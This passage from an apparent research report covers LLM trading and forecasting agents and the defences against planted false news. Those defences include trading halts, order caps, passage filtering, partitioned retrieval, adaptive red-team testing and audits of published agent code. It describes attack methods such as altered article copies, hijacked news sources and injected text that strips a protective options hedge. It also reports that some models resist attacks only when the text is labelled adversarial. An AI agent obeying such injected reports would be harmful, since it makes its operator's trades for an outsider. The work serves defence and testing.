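The halt also interrupts normal trading. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of the hour. Luna's agents never traded in calm hours, so the halt did not affect them then.

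The agents triggered these halts themselves. In the simulated market, three standard deviations are less than 0.25% of the price, and one order of 300 shares moves the price by 0.12%. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. The higher threshold and the hard limits together still kept every drawdown within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

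An operator can't copy either threshold, because many real stocks move by 0.25% in an ordinary minute. The operator has to base the threshold on the stock's normal movements, perhaps with a separate value for the more volatile minutes after the market opens. An attacker might trigger the halt by selling a thinly traded stock, which would keep the system from trading for ten minutes but could not make it place an order.

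### How far the simulation applies

Wang and Saxena tried 15 settings with different numbers of traders, price effects and decision times, and found that the crash did not depend on one particular set of assumptions. In every setting, the halt and hard limits kept the drawdown within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents. They also let Luna make live decisions for each agent in 15 runs, and the market crashed as often as it had with the measured probabilities.

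The number of agents needed for a crash is much less certain. When each agent followed its own schedule of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, and 600 did in 97%. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did. In a market five times as deep, about 1,500 agents were needed to cause a crash, roughly 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026. All of them would have to trade the same stock in the same way.

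Having 400 DeepSeek agents decide every minute instead of every four minutes increased the largest fall from 17.3% to 35.9%. A faster model therefore can't replace a trading halt.

The simulation has only one stock and lasts one hour, and traders who know the stock's true value always return to buy it. In a real crisis such buyers may hesitate, so prices could recover more slowly. The models' decisions rest on only nine answers for each combination of price change, position and report, and none of the three models was among the strongest available in December 2026. Each control also applied to all agents at once. A single operator who adopts a halt can keep an account from joining a crash, but can't prevent the crash if most other agents lack such a control.

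### Limits for options

A buyer of shares can lose no more than they spent, but this limit doesn't apply to every option. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, and its seller must buy them at that price if asked. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood announced in July 2026 that all its U.S. customers could let agents trade options.

Suppose an agent sells a put at $100 and buys another at $95 as protection. Each covers 100 shares, and the agent receives $1 a share overall. If the stock becomes worthless, it loses

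(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

Now suppose that misleading text persuades the agent to leave out the protective put. If it still receives $1 a share, the worst loss is

(100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

The agent still forecasts that the price will hold up, so a check on the direction of its forecast would not detect the change. A cap on spending would not detect it either, because the agent has spent less. Wang and Saxena recommend that a program calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before it allows the order. They have not tested attacks on agents that trade options.

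### What regulators require

Regulators already require similar controls for conventional automated trading. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the European Union, the RTS 6 standard requires algorithmic traders to check orders before submitting them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once.

The first enforcement action under the SEC's rule followed an accident in 2012. Old code at the trading firm Knight Capital became active again on one server and sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. No attacker or language model was involved, but the firm lacked the same safeguard, a control outside the trading program to stop its orders.

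The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees U.S. brokers, expects them to fit these controls to their business and document any changes made during the day, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA's rules are technology-neutral and that firms remain responsible for compliance when they use AI.

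A broker's limits won't necessarily protect its customer from false news. A credit limit would normally allow a $16,000 order from an account with $20,000 of buying power. An operator who wants the $800 cap has to add it separately.

FINRA gave more specific advice on agents in its report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggested that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs and decide who has the authority to shut an agent down. It also suggested keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. The advice is not binding. A forecaster that can only propose trades to a separate program comes closer to following it than an agent with direct access to a brokerage account.

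Controls at individual firms may not be enough if many agents react together, so the Bank of England is considering market-wide circuit breakers. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) also warned that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

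## How the layers work together

How much a second layer helps depends on whether it stops attacks that the first one misses. Each layer also interferes with some genuine news, so adding layers does some harm even when nobody attacks.

### When protection multiplies

Suppose a text filter misses 10% of false reports and a source check misses 20%. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect only 2% to get past both. That is correct only if reports that fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the source check. For an attack *x* and *n* layers that fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is

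p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × pₙ(x),

where pᵢ(x) is the chance that the attack gets past layer *i*.

These chances differ between attacks, and the attacker decides which attack to use. An adaptive attacker knows which defences are in place and changes the attack to suit them. The operator should therefore plan for the highest value of this product over all available attacks:

max over x of [p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × pₙ(x)].

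With invented figures for two layers and two attacks, the difference looks like this:

| Attack | Gets past the text filter | Gets past the source check | Gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Altered genuine article | 60% | 50% | 30% |

In an equal mix of the two attacks, 32.5% get past the filter and 45% get past the source check. An operator who multiplied these averages would expect about 15% to get past both. An adaptive attacker would use only altered articles and get past both layers 30% of the time.

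Making the filter even better at catching invented reports would not help, because this attacker doesn't use them. A source check that let through only 5% of altered articles would cut the attacker's best chance from 30% to 3%. An operator choosing a second layer should therefore look at what gets past the first, and give less weight to the new layer's average performance.

Two layers can also fail on the same attack, for example when one language model runs both, or when a forecaster and a verifier make the same mistakes. Multiplying the layers' miss rates then underestimates how many attacks get through. Outside finance, Maloyan (2026) reports in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that several layers of defence against prompt injection lowered the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%.

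### How false alarms accumulate

If any one of several layers can block a genuine item, their false alarms accumulate. Three independent layers with false-positive rates of 5%, 10% and 5% disturb

1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 18.8%

of genuine cases. If the layers always raised their false alarms on the same items, the figure would be 10%, and if they never did, it would be 20%. Overlap is therefore good for genuine news, although overlap in what the layers miss is bad for security.

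A defence that disturbs a small share of news items can disturb a much larger share of forecasts. If each forecast uses ten items and a filter wrongly removes 5% of items, about 40% of forecasts lose at least one.

The operator could instead block an item only when two detectors both flag it. With independent false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, both would flag only 0.5% of genuine items. But if each detector independently catches 90% of false reports, both would flag only 81% of them. The operator could also let a doubtful item through and limit the size of any trade based on it, so that a false alarm loses only part of the profit.

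### Passage filtering and partitioned retrieval together

In November 2026, Zhang and Stadie measured how well two layers, partitioned retrieval and passage filtering, work together. Several invented articles about the same event can defeat partitioned retrieval, and a genuine article with one altered fact can defeat passage filtering.

In the combined system, each of the eight runs filters the five passages from its own part of the archive before it forecasts. The tests used the three inexpensive models, with 41 to 46 stock questions for each attack:

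| Articles in the archive | Reversal rate, partitioned retrieval alone | Reversal rate, both defences | Runs that retrieved a copy | Runs with a copy left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 4 invented | 38% | 11% | 36% | 0.3% |
| 1 altered | 12% | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| 4 altered | 17% | 7% | 30% | 15% |
| 8 altered | 18% | 14% | 46% | 24% |
| 16 altered | 26% | 18% | 67% | 38% |

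The pair stopped both four-article attacks, judging by the roughly 9% of forecasts that reverse by chance in an undefended group of eight runs. The filter removed almost every copy of the invented story, so spreading copies across the archive did not help the attacker. It missed the altered article in about half of the runs that had retrieved it. But with four copies, only about one run in eight still contained a copy after filtering, and the attacker needs at least four of the eight runs to control the median.

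An attacker has to publish many copies of an altered article to defeat both defences together. With sixteen copies, an average of three runs in eight still contained a copy after filtering. On 38% of the questions, a majority of the runs still contained a copy.

Zhang and Stadie had decided in advance to count a result as defeat if the reversal rate rose at least 10 points above its four-article level, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The 11-point rise at sixteen articles met this rule, but with only 42 questions the interval ran from 2 to 20 points. The 18% is also not clearly different from the 9% expected by chance. The evidence is firmer for the share of decisions that changed in any way, which was 17% under attack and 9% without an attack.

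The failure at sixteen articles is therefore partial, but a determined attacker could probably cause a worse one. Zhang and Stadie tested no more than sixteen copies and did not tune them to get past the filter. At eight and sixteen copies, they could no longer distinguish the results of the two defences together from those of partitioned retrieval alone, so the filter may have been adding little.

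The pair was expensive on days without an attack:

| With no attack | Eight ordinary runs | Partitioned retrieval | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differ from those of the ordinary system | 9% (when repeated) | 25% | 29% |
| Forecasts too small to act on | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| Genuine passages removed by the filter | None | None | 39% |
| Model calls per forecast | 8 | 8 | 48 |

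The system produced a reason to trade on 24% of occasions instead of 38%. Partitioned retrieval accounted for most of the changed decisions, and the filter accounted for only about three percentage points of the drop. Taking the median probably reduced the effect of some of the filter's mistakes, because a passage missing from one run has little effect on the other seven.

Of the 48 model calls, 40 judge passages and eight produce forecasts, whereas a single-retrieval forecaster needs one call. In Zhang and Stadie's experiments, a single-retrieval forecast cost about $0.003 in model fees. Even if every call in the combined system cost that much, the total would be about $0.14, less than the $0.26 they paid for each forecast by the AIA Forecaster. For most operators, the lost news and missed trades will matter more than the fees.

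### Why open-web systems can't use the pair

A system that searches the open web uses someone else's index, so it cannot divide the archive before searching. Giving each agent a different query doesn't separate the evidence, because one fabricated article can match every query. The published designs of the two deployed systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt describe no defence of this kind.

These systems can still use passage filtering, but an altered article gets past it. They could also give each agent search results from a separate group of publishers. Zhang and Stadie propose isolating sources this way but have not tested it. An attacker with several websites could still reach several agents unless the system detected that the sites had the same owner.

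An operator could instead build an archive from licensed feeds and a fixed list of websites. This would make partitioned retrieval possible, but the forecaster would miss anything published elsewhere.

### Wang and Saxena's three-stage design

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena described a reference defence that other researchers could test and improve. It has three stages, and a developer can replace or remove any of them:

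1. A text filter looks for injected instructions and very urgent wording. It passes the item, adds a warning or blocks it.
2. A second program compares the item with the agent's real price indicators, a table of companies and reports from other sources. It combines the results into a trust score from 0 to 1.
3. A cap limits how far the item can change the agent's position, in proportion to the trust score.

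Wang and Saxena specified this defence but did not measure it, so its attack success rate and false-positive rate are unknown. Their other results give some idea of what each stage could do. The text filter would also flag genuine breaking news, and they included the filter partly to show other developers this drawback.

The comparison with price indicators should expose a fabricated indicator panel, but it cannot disprove a false report that a chief executive has been arrested. The company table would catch a report about the wrong firm. The comparison across sources could treat copies of the same report as independent confirmation. The cap would therefore have to provide most of the protection against an invented fact that names the right company and appears on several websites.

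The attack success rate would reflect little of the cap's benefit. If the cap reduced a false sale of Larkmoor shares from 300 to 16, the attack would still count as a success, although the cap had prevented about 95% of the sale. An operator who tests this design should also record the size of the trades an attack causes.

Wang and Saxena expect operators to adopt caps first, along with smaller positions when confidence is low. Both need only an extra model call and a change in the format of the agent's output.

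### A complete design for Larkmoor

Larkmoor's operator has an archive that can be divided, and makes five-day forecasts in the evening, so there is time to look for confirmation before the market opens. The following design suits those conditions. Its thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has tested the whole design:

| Layer | Input | Rule | Authority | If the layer stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
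| Input rules | Raw text, and prices from two vendors | Clean the characters, remove hidden text, check dates, units and company, and compare prices | Blocks an item or holds a price | The item or price stays out of the evidence |
| Origin and copy check | Original text, signatures, publishers' own pages and ownership records | Verify the origin, look for contradictions and group copies | Sets the number of independent sources | The item counts as unverified and confirms nothing |
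| Partitioned retrieval with filter | Archive with each group of copies in one part | Eight runs search separate parts, and the filter judges only passages of unverified origin | Removes passages and limits a report to one run | With fewer than seven runs, there is no forecast |
| Reasoning check | Each run's claims, quotations and numbers | Accept only the operator's criteria, and redo the arithmetic in code | Rejects a run | The run does not count |
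| Event check | Main events in all eight runs, with their sources | Until a second source or the company confirms an event, allow only orders that make sense whether or not it happened | Blocks an order | There is no order |
| Order cap | Broker's prices and positions, and the number of sources | Trade at most $4,000 a day on one event, or $800 if it is unconfirmed | Reduces an order | There are no new orders |
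| Halt and loss limit | Broker's prices and positions | Freeze orders for ten minutes after a rapid fall, and stop trading after a 3% loss | Blocks all new orders | The connection to the broker closes |

Seven runs are enough because the median of seven forecasts can tolerate three corrupted ones, as many as the median of eight can. The connection to the broker should stay open only while it receives a regular signal from the program that enforces the halt. If that program crashes, the signal stops and the system can no longer trade.

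The first example is the single invented report that Larkmoor has lost its largest customer. The report comes from an unknown website, so the filter reads it and will almost certainly remove it. If the filter misses it, only one run reads it. The event check then finds an unconfirmed event, with a forecast return of −6% if the report is true and +1.3% if it is false. Neither buying nor selling makes sense in both cases, so the system does not trade, and the attacker has prevented a purchase without causing a sale.

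Sixteen altered copies of a genuine article are harder to stop. The copy check should group most of them with the original and detect that one figure differs. At the detection rates that Metales and colleagues measured for reworded articles, it would miss between one and three of the sixteen. Those copies and the main group could together reach up to four parts of the archive, just enough to affect the median if the filter also missed them. So the attacker would probably need more than sixteen copies to succeed regularly. Zhang and Stadie also suggest counting near-copies as one source, but have not measured how much genuine news this would lose.

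The planted rule about inventories reaches the reasoning check, which rejects any run that relies on it. The rule is on only one web page, so the other seven runs can still produce a forecast.

A false report from a hijacked news agency is the most dangerous case. The origin check verifies the agency, so the report bypasses the filter. If other newsrooms rewrite the story without checking it, the copy check may treat their versions as independent. The reports then reach several runs, the median falls below −1% and the event check finds what looks like confirmation. Only the order cap and the halt remain as defences. The cap reduces the sale from 300 shares to 80, worth $4,000 at $50 each.

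In their review of trading designs, Wang and Saxena replayed four real hoaxes, including the Emulex press release and posts from fake verified accounts. A check of the source label alone would probably have let these through too.

The design also has drawbacks when the news is true, because the event check delays a sale until someone confirms the report. If the filter removes the report, the event check never receives it, and the system may buy shares just before they fall. The operator could send removed reports of major events to the event check, but an attacker could then block purchases more easily.

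The event check looks at all eight runs because the median would hide an exclusive report that only one had read. Lu and Zhang similarly recommend that a system widen its range of uncertainty when forecasts disagree, instead of committing to the median. They also suggest comparing forecasts with market prices or crowd predictions. For Larkmoor, a sudden gap between the system's forecasts and those of human analysts would be a reason to investigate.

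Finally, the cap affects ordinary trades. Without an attack, the operator's rule is to buy 100 shares for $5,000. The $4,000 cap reduces this to 80 shares even if the evidence is sound.

### The order of the layers

The input rules come first because they take almost no computation and save model calls on items that are plainly wrong. The copy check has to finish before the system divides the archive, or copies of one story will end up in different parts. The filter comes after the search, so it checks at most 40 passages per forecast instead of the several thousand in the archive.

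An early layer can also make a later one less effective. Suppose a run retrieves four genuine passages and one altered article, and the filter misses the altered article. If the filter removes 39% of genuine passages, about 2.4 of the four remain on average, and the altered article's share of the evidence rises from 20% to about 29%. Lu and Zhang saw a similar effect when a stricter relevance rule removed more genuine articles than fabricated ones. The operator should therefore record how much evidence each layer removes and withhold the forecast if too little is left.

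### Shared components

Two layers that rely on the same component can fail together. In the Larkmoor design, the event check and the order cap both use the number of independent sources. If the copy check counts rewritten copies as separate reports, the event check lets the order through and the cap rises from $800 to $4,000. The $4,000 maximum and the halt should therefore depend only on data from the broker.

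Using one model for two layers creates the same problem. In Zhang and Stadie's combined test, the forecasting model also filtered the passages, so if it missed a plausible false detail when filtering, it would probably miss it again when forecasting. A different model could act as the filter, but this would help only if its mistakes differed from the forecaster's.

In *SoK*, a review of the security of AI agents that buy, sell and make payments, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a systematic way to find such problems. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether an attacker who compromised the first could cause harm at the second without defeating the second's own defences. They identified twelve such routes, some still speculative. At Larkmoor, someone who could edit the ownership records could raise the order cap without touching its code.

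Layers can also share a computer or a password. If the agent can run programs on the machine that enforces the order cap, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to change the cap. The limits should run on a separate machine, and only that machine should have the brokerage account password. Wang and Saxena also recommend giving agents that analyse news read-only access to data, and requiring approval from two separate signals for large or urgent orders.

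### How much delay the layers add

Running layers in parallel takes only as long as the slowest layer, whereas running them in sequence adds up their delays. The eight runs can happen in parallel, and each run can judge its five passages in parallel. The 48 model calls then take about as long as two calls in a row, plus the time for the search and a little more for the reasoning check.

Confirmation may take hours, but Larkmoor's operator has that long before the market opens on Tuesday. A trader who needs to react within a minute could skip the wait and accept a very small cap on unconfirmed news. In either case, the system should cancel the order if the price has moved too far by the time the checks finish.

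The halt must never wait for the other layers. Wang and Saxena recommend that the halt also cancel nonessential open orders, and that the agent not start another round of analysis during a shock.

### What published trading systems contain

Published systems have few of these layers. Wang and Saxena selected 15 trading-agent designs from 127 papers for their September 2026 review. Two reviewers rated each design on four measures of how it copes with market shocks and five measures of security. They rated only what the papers describe, so a running system could have controls that its paper doesn't mention.

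No design received full credit on any of the four measures for market shocks, and 39 of the 60 ratings were "no credit". None of the papers describes a halt that works without calling the model. Six mention some way to contain losses, but none makes it a fixed rule that the system must follow.

Security ratings were somewhat better, mainly because partial credit was common. Only nine of 75 ratings were for full credit, in each case because the design lacked the part an attacker would target, such as long-term memory. Seven designs have no control over the reliability of their sources. Six combine information through methods such as voting, ranking or debate, which can reduce ordinary noise but may not stop a planted story. The other two use selected or simulated inputs.

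Wang and Saxena then examined the code of the seven systems for which it had been released: FinMem, StockAgent, FinAgent, FinRobot, QuantAgent, TradingAgents and ContestTrade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for each control three times and cited the relevant lines. The three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. A separate search for known code patterns checked the most important points, and rereading the code settled disagreements.

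None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss, position cap or loss limit outside the model. TradingAgents has a stop-loss field, but the model fills it in as part of its report. FinAgent includes a strategy with a stop-loss that the main program never uses.

The code received the same rating as the paper in 39 of 63 cases. It received a better rating in 21, ten of them because none of the releases can send an order to a broker. It received a worse rating in three, all for QuantAgent, whose release contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss described in its paper.

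The audit also found weaknesses that could let an attack spread from one layer to another. ContestTrade and FinRobot can run code written by the model on the operator's computer without isolating it, so a malicious headline could affect that computer as well as the forecast. FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents save notes or documents for later use without checking them. In StockAgent, every agent reads the others' posts unfiltered, so one corrupted agent can mislead the rest.

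These are research prototypes, and commercial systems may have controls that outsiders cannot see. But a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which Wang and Saxena cite, found that 72% of U.S. banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting their failures. The missing limits may also matter little while a prototype trades only on past data, but they become important once someone connects it to a brokerage account. TradingAgents alone had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2026.

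## How to test whether the defences hold

Nobody has tested the complete design for Larkmoor, and results for single layers can't show how it would perform. Its operator should test it before giving it access to a brokerage account. A careless test will often overrate the defences. For example, a defence can stop every attack by blocking all news, and an attack that fails today may succeed after a small change.

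### The order of the tests

The operator can replay past questions with an archive that holds only news from before each forecast date. The tests have six steps:

1. Decide what the attacker can do, which questions to ask, what to measure and what result counts as failure.
2. Run the system without defences, twice with no attack and then under attack.
3. Add each layer on its own.
4. Turn on all the layers together.
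5. Remove one layer at a time from the full system.
6. Tell the attacker about the defences and let them change the attack.

The first step is to fix the measures before any run, which keeps the operator from choosing a flattering one after seeing the results. Zhang and Stadie set in advance the smallest forecast that would count as a reason to trade, such as 0.5% over one day or 1.5% over five days for a single stock. They also decided that their main result would count as repeated on stock questions from ForecastBench if the 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate either included the original 82% or lay entirely above 60%. The new rate was 72%, with an interval from 60% to 84%, so it met the first condition. Without a rule, they could have called 72% either a confirmation or a weaker effect.

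Testing a layer on its own shows what it can stop, but its contribution to the full system has to be measured by removing it. The two results can differ widely. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, corroboration alone cut the average fall after a false report from 9.6% to 0.1%. Removing corroboration from the full set of three controls raised the fall only to 1.1%, because the halt and the hard limits prevented most of the damage. An operator who saw only the second result might drop corroboration as unnecessary.

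With seven layers, these steps require 16 versions of the system: one without defences, seven with a single layer, seven with one layer missing and one with everything. Testing every combination would require 2⁷, or 128. The operator has to run each version with false news, ordinary news and important genuine news. Some layers also depend on others. For example, the order cap uses the number of independent sources, so the operator has to supply that number by hand when testing the cap alone.

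The last step matters most, because someone who doesn't know the defences can't tailor an attack to them. Nasr and colleagues (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). In *FinVault*, a benchmark of attacks on financial agents, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite that work as a reason to distrust existing agent benchmarks.

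An adaptive tester identifies the assumptions behind each layer and changes the attack to violate them. The tester then adapts the attack to the whole system, since a change that defeats one layer may make the attack easier for another to catch. The operator should set limits on the attacker in advance, including the number of articles and attempts allowed and whether the attacker sees the forecasts. The final measurement should use questions that neither the attacker nor the defender has used for tuning.

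Published tests are incomplete. Lu and Zhang bypassed each of three defences but did not test them in combination. Zhang and Stadie adapted their attack to each of two defences and then to both together, but did not refine the articles against the filter. Wang and Saxena tried a false text written specifically for their debate design, and it raised the attack's success rate from 97% to 100%. This is little evidence of how much an attacker gains from knowing the design, because the original text left almost no room for improvement.

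### Separating an attack from noise

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a different decision after a change to the system does not prove that the change caused it. The simplest control is to run the same system again unchanged. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, 18% of decisions changed on such a rerun, compared with 27% when they turned on the passage filter.

The difference of nine percentage points is only a rough measure of what the filter did. Some decisions that the filter changed would have changed by chance anyway. If the two kinds of change were independent and never cancelled each other out, the filter's own effect *x* would satisfy

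1 − (1 − 0.18)(1 − *x*) = 0.27,

which gives about 11%. The 95% intervals, 22% to 32% with the filter and 14% to 23% for the rerun, also overlap slightly, so the true effect could be much smaller than nine points. The definition of a decision matters too. When Zhang and Stadie halved the smallest forecast that counted as a reason to trade, the filter changed 32% of decisions, and when they doubled it, 26%.

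The tester also puts a neutral or genuine article in the false one's position, because a rerun alone does not show whether any extra article would have had the same effect. Lu and Zhang used balanced articles for this. The false articles pushed 74% of low forecasts above 50%, compared with 30% for balanced articles, and 62% of high forecasts below 50%, compared with 17%. The effects were therefore almost equal, at 44 and 45 percentage points. Without the comparison, the false articles would have seemed better at raising forecasts than lowering them.

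Wang and Saxena's main experiment lacks this control, so their 150 attack-free runs rule out chance as the explanation, but not the effect of adding any block of text. The false report of an arrest stopped working without its named source or urgent wording, which is indirect evidence that extra text alone was not enough in that case. The same may not hold for the other reports.

Testers also need to compare each design's decisions under attack with the decisions the same design makes without an attack. Suppose that without an attack, a single agent would hold a company's shares and a debating group of agents would buy more. A false report then persuades the group to hold. A tester who compares the group with the single agent will see no difference, although the attack has prevented a purchase.

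Wang and Saxena first compared their multi-agent designs with the single agent's decisions. They then rescored the same 600 attacked runs, 200 for each design, against what each design had decided without an attack:

| Design | Compared with the single agent | Compared with its own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Aggregator | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Debate | 74.5% | 83.5% |

The rescoring added 18 successful attacks for the debate design and only one for the aggregator design. Wang and Saxena had recorded the decisions from the attacked runs, so they needed new decisions only for the baselines. Testers should likewise compare a defended forecaster's attacked forecasts with its own forecasts on a day without an attack. Otherwise, they may mistake changes caused by the defence for effects of the attack.

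### Success at a fixed false-positive rate

An attack success rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter that removes every article also stops every false report. Most detectors produce a score, and the system blocks items that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more genuine news. To compare two defences fairly, a tester has to set both to the same false-positive rate.

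Plotting the results for many thresholds gives a curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the remaining attack success rate on the vertical one. The undefended system is at the far left, with no false positives and the full attack success rate. A better defence has a curve closer to the bottom left corner. Curves can cross, as these invented figures show:

| False-positive rate | Attack success with defence A | Attack success with defence B |
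|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 30% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 22% |

An operator who can tolerate losing only 1% of genuine news would do better with defence B, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise that defence A cuts attack success to 5%. A filter that outputs only yes or no, like the one Zhang and Stadie tested, gives only one point on the curve. To draw the whole curve, the tester would have to have the model output a score, such as the probability that a passage is fabricated.

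Yang and colleagues measured three guard models, which are models trained to flag dangerous requests:

| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22% | 12% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of harmless requests than of attacks, so random flagging at the same overall rate would have worked better. Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard are harder to compare because their false-positive rates differ. If Llama Guard 4 checked only a random 41% of requests and the rest were let through, it would flag about 12% of harmless requests, the same as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, and 25% of attacks. That is slightly better than GPT-OSS-Safeguard's 22%, but the test had only 107 harmless requests, too few to establish such a small difference.

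The choice of harmless items can also distort the result. Wang and Saxena's proposed test measures false positives by rerunning their 15 stocks with the ordinary news feed. If that feed contains no reports of arrests, a filter that blocks all such reports could show no false positives. The harmless items should therefore include true reports as dramatic as the false ones.

Wang and Saxena's proposal includes two attack success rates as reference points, 61.7% for the undefended agent and 9.5% for the aggregator design, but these come from different tests. In the first, they used 15 stocks and 25 false texts, and counted an attack as successful if it changed either the action or the number of shares. In the second, they used eight stocks and five texts, and counted only changes in the action. The undefended agent's rate in that test was 75%. They put the aggregator's false-positive rate at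 about zero, but did not test it with important genuine news.

### Tests that make a model look safe

Nothing in the input should reveal that it is part of a test. Wang and Saxena's false text changed 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, but none when it was labelled as adversarial. The label also lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate from 60% to 34%, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 70% with or without it. A tester who used only labelled text would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and that GPT-4o-mini was about half as susceptible as GPT-4.1-mini.

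The headline version also moved the text from the end of the news to the beginning, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Testing all four combinations of label and position would separate the two effects. A real attacker would not label the text, so the unlabelled result is more relevant to an operator.

Famous hoaxes can also be misleading tests, because a model may have read about them in training. When Wang and Saxena replayed the false 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House in 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of decisions. In 98 of the 116 other replies, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", the model sold in 96% of decisions. It had apparently relied on training data about the event, which would not help it against a new hoax.

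They replayed three other hoaxes as well. The table shows how often each model sold, using the edited version of the 2013 tweet:

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, with another company's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White House tweet, edited | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
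| Fake Eli Lilly tweet (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna almost always held its shares after the two explosion reports, usually with the explanation that the news needed confirmation, but it sold every time it was given the Emulex release. A tester who had used only the explosion reports would have concluded that Luna checks its sources. An operator therefore needs to test with many new false reports of different kinds, about events that cannot be in any model's training data.

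A test on past questions must also keep the answers out of the evidence. Suppose the forecaster has to predict, as of 1 May, how Larkmoor's shares will move by 8 May. A web page dated 30 April may have been updated later to include the price on 5 May, and a search for pages dated before 1 May would still return it. The forecaster would then seem accurate, and it might ignore a false report because it had already read the later price, which could make a useless defence look effective.

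Lu and Zhang avoid this by using crawl times, because a copy saved on 30 April can't contain news from 5 May. They checked the 10,000 articles that their system retrieved and found none from after the cutoff. They also cite research showing that date filters in search engines let later information through, and that telling a model to ignore what it knows about the future doesn't work.

Answers can also leak into a test from the model's training data. Zhang and Stadie asked four models, without letting them search, about 18 prediction-market questions whose outcomes were already known. Three models recalled none of the answers, and Grok 4.20 recalled one. Removing that question, and four others whose false articles were faulty, left the overall reversal rate at 74%.

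### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

An operator might expect a successful attack to make forecasts less accurate. Zhang and Stadie compared forecasts on 183 stock questions with what the shares later did, using three inexpensive 2026 models that had read one false article. The table shows how often the forecasts had the right direction:

| The attacker's direction | Questions | Without the attack | With the attack |
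|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The average rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. But the forecasts now usually matched the attacker's guesses, right or wrong, so anyone who traded on them was mostly making the attacker's bets.

If *s* is the share of questions on which the attacker's direction turns out right, accuracy under attack is

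86%*s* + 15%(1 − *s*).

In this test, the attacker had to choose a direction before the shares moved and was right on 96 of 183 questions (*s* = 52%), which gives the forecaster an accuracy of 52% under attack. Without the attack, the forecaster was right slightly less than half the time, so the attack left its average accuracy almost unchanged. If the attacker's direction were right on only 20% of questions, accuracy would fall to about 29%, and the operator would be more likely to notice.

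Most of the questions in Lu and Zhang's tests resolved to "no", so false articles arguing for "no" slightly improved their more cautious forecaster's Brier score. Five articles arguing for "yes" worsened it from 0.184 to 0.432 (lower is better).

Profit can be just as misleading. In a simulation of two months of trading in six stocks, Wang and Saxena repeatedly gave their agent false good news. Each account held $10,000 of the investor's own money and could borrow another $10,000. On average, the attacked accounts ended with $1,309 more than they would have had without the attack, because most of the stocks rose. The gain was $4,904 for Micron, and the median was $746. But the attack also increased the accounts' largest falls from their peaks by an average of 7.9 percentage points. An owner who checked only the final balance could have missed that an outsider was controlling the agent.

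A test should therefore report accuracy separately for the questions the attacker got right and those the attacker got wrong, which can also show whether a defence removes the harm. On ForecastBench questions where the attacker was wrong, the false article lowered accuracy by 25 points without a filter. With passage filtering, accuracy was four points higher with the attack than without the attack, a difference that chance could explain. An operator can't make this comparison in live trading without knowing which reports are false, so the system has to monitor the evidence behind each forecast as well as the results.

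### What no failures in 60 trials means

Suppose Larkmoor's complete system resists all 60 attacks in a test. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 trials, this is 4.9%. If someone attacked the system on each of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, a failure rate of 4.9% would mean about 12 successful attacks. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials:

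| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
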